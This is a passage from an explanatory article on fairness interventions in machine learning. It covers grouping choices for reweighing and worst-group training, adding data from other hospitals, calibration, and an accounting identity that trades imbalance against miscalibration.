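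They recreated this structure in four image and text datasets. In their X-ray version, the model had to detect fluid around the lungs. In the training data, patients with a pacemaker usually had fluid and those without one usually didn't. This pattern held for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other, and was absent from the test data. The table averages two methods over the four datasets. One method samples all groups equally often, and the other minimizes the loss on the worst group.

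| Groups used for mitigation (X-ray version) | Accuracy for the worse-off sex | Accuracy gap between the sexes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.705 | 6.4 |
| Sex | 0.694 | 7.2 |
| Pacemaker and label | 0.779 | 3.2 |
| Sex, pacemaker and label | 0.792 | 2.0 |

Grouping by the feature that caused the problem helped the worse-off sex, but grouping by sex did not. The differences between the first two rows are within the noise, but using the attribute that showed the disparity lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 combinations of dataset and method.

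The formula for reweighing leads to the same conclusion. Half of each sex had a positive label in the training data, so reweighing by sex would give everyone a weight of one. The base rate was 87.5% among people with a pacemaker and 12.5% among those without, so reweighing by pacemaker would give weights of 0.57 to the common combinations of pacemaker status and label and 4 to the rare ones. These weights would balance the four combinations, as equal sampling does.

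Alloula and colleagues explain the results by calculating how close each grouping could bring the training data to the unbiased test data. Grouping by sex couldn't bring the two any closer, while grouping by all three variables could make them match. This distance correlated strongly with performance, but calculating it requires knowing the cause of the bias and what unbiased data would look like, and developers rarely know either. The experiments also covered only misleading correlations, not wrong labels or groups with too few records.

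### Adding data from elsewhere

Collecting more data is often the first suggestion when a model performs badly for a group. New records can change group shares and the overall base rate, both of which reweighing leaves unchanged. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, studied the effect of adding data with intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. They trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from the same hospital or another, and tested on 400 patients from the first.

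Adding data could help one group and harm another. At one hospital, adding records from any source improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but nearly always reduced it for patients in the "Other" category. Three common ways of choosing a source were unreliable. Accuracy for a group didn't depend significantly on how much the new data raised the group's share, or on how closely its added members resembled the hospital's own patients, and adding more members didn't consistently help.

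In the experiments, the best guide to whether new data would improve accuracy for a group was what Tan and colleagues call mean discrepancy, the difference between the group's rate of positive predictions and its actual base rate in the test data. Accuracy tended to rise when the new data reduced this discrepancy. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients from a group with a base rate of 10%, and adds 1,000 patients from the same group at a second hospital, where the base rate is 30%. The group is now larger, but its base rate in the training data is 20%, so the model is likely to predict too many positives at the first hospital.

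Part of that relationship is true by definition, because a model that predicts too many or too few positives must make at least as many errors as the difference between the predicted and actual counts. A hospital can measure this difference only if it has reliable labels for the group. The comparisons are also noisy. At the hospital where "Other" patients lost accuracy, they made up 5% of patients, or about 20 in a test set of 400. In a second dataset, adding emergency patients lowered accuracy for Black urgent-care patients by 4.2 points, but there were only 17 of them, so the drop amounts to less than one patient.

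Tan and colleagues also tried calibration, which adjusts a model's scores after training so that they match observed rates. They recommend combining it with a good choice of data, but the benefit varied by group. With the best data source, calibration increased the average gain from 6.1 to 8.7 points for "Other" patients but reduced it from 4.2 to 3.4 for Black patients. With the worst source, it increased the loss from 3.4 to 13.0 points for "Other" patients and from 4.1 to 5.9 for Black patients.

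### Why unfairness moves between measures

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, offer an explanation for why a method that improves one fairness measure often worsens another. They consider two kinds of unfairness in a model's scores. Imbalance, $\delta_B$, is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration, $\delta_C$, is the difference between the groups' actual outcome rates among people with the same score. Both are weighted sums that give more weight to outcomes or scores shared by many people from both groups. For a two-valued outcome $Y$ and group $G$,

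$$\delta_B + \delta_C = \text{MSE}\cdot\big[P(G=1\mid Y=1) - P(G=1\mid Y=0)\big]$$

where MSE is the average squared difference between score and outcome. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget.

The proof starts from the covariance between group and outcome. If the scores $Z$ are calibrated for the population as a whole, then

$$\text{Cov}(Y,G) = \delta_C + \text{Cov}(Z,G), \qquad \text{Cov}(Z,G) = \delta_B + d\,\text{Cov}(Y,G)$$

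where $d$ is the difference in average score between people with positive and negative outcomes. Adding the equations gives $\delta_B + \delta_C = (1-d)\,\text{Cov}(Y,G)$. For calibrated scores, $1-d$ equals the MSE divided by the variance of $Y$, which leads to the identity.

In the example with two equal-sized groups, suppose the model knows only each person's group. Without weights, it predicts that group's base rate, 30% or 10%, but with reweighing it predicts 20% for everyone.

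| | MSE | Imbalance | Miscalibration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.15 | 0.047 | 0 | 0.047 |
| Reweighing | 0.16 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Reweighing removes the imbalance, but a score of 20% now means a 30% chance in one group and a 10% chance in the other. The total also rises slightly because the scores are less accurate.

Two of the three dataset properties determine the bracket in the identity, which equals

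$$\frac{P(a)\,P(b)\,(p_a-p_b)}{P(Y=1)\,P(Y=0)}$$

for groups $a$ and $b$ with base rates $p_a$ and $p_b$. With equal base rates, the budget is zero. It also shrinks towards zero as one group becomes very small, but only because it is a total for the whole population, so each member of a small group can still be treated very unfairly. Entanglement does not appear in the bracket. It can affect the model's accuracy and how the total divides between imbalance and miscalibration.

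Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and a bank marketing dataset, using attribute-blind models. They compared methods including AIF360's reweighing, an equalized-odds constraint and several kinds of post-processing. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other and to lose accuracy, and the lost accuracy enlarged the budget.

The identity holds only if the scores are calibrated for the population as a whole. For example, 20% of all people with a score of 20% must have the outcome. Fairness methods often break this calibration, and Elzayn and Goldin recalibrated the models before measuring them. The identity also covers only one attribute with two groups. For outcomes with more than two values, better accuracy no longer guarantees a smaller total.

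The two sums are net figures, so unfairness in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, a model can have a total of zero and still score one group too high among positives and too low among negatives. The identity also assumes that recorded outcomes are correct, so label bias distorts both the measured budget and the measured error.
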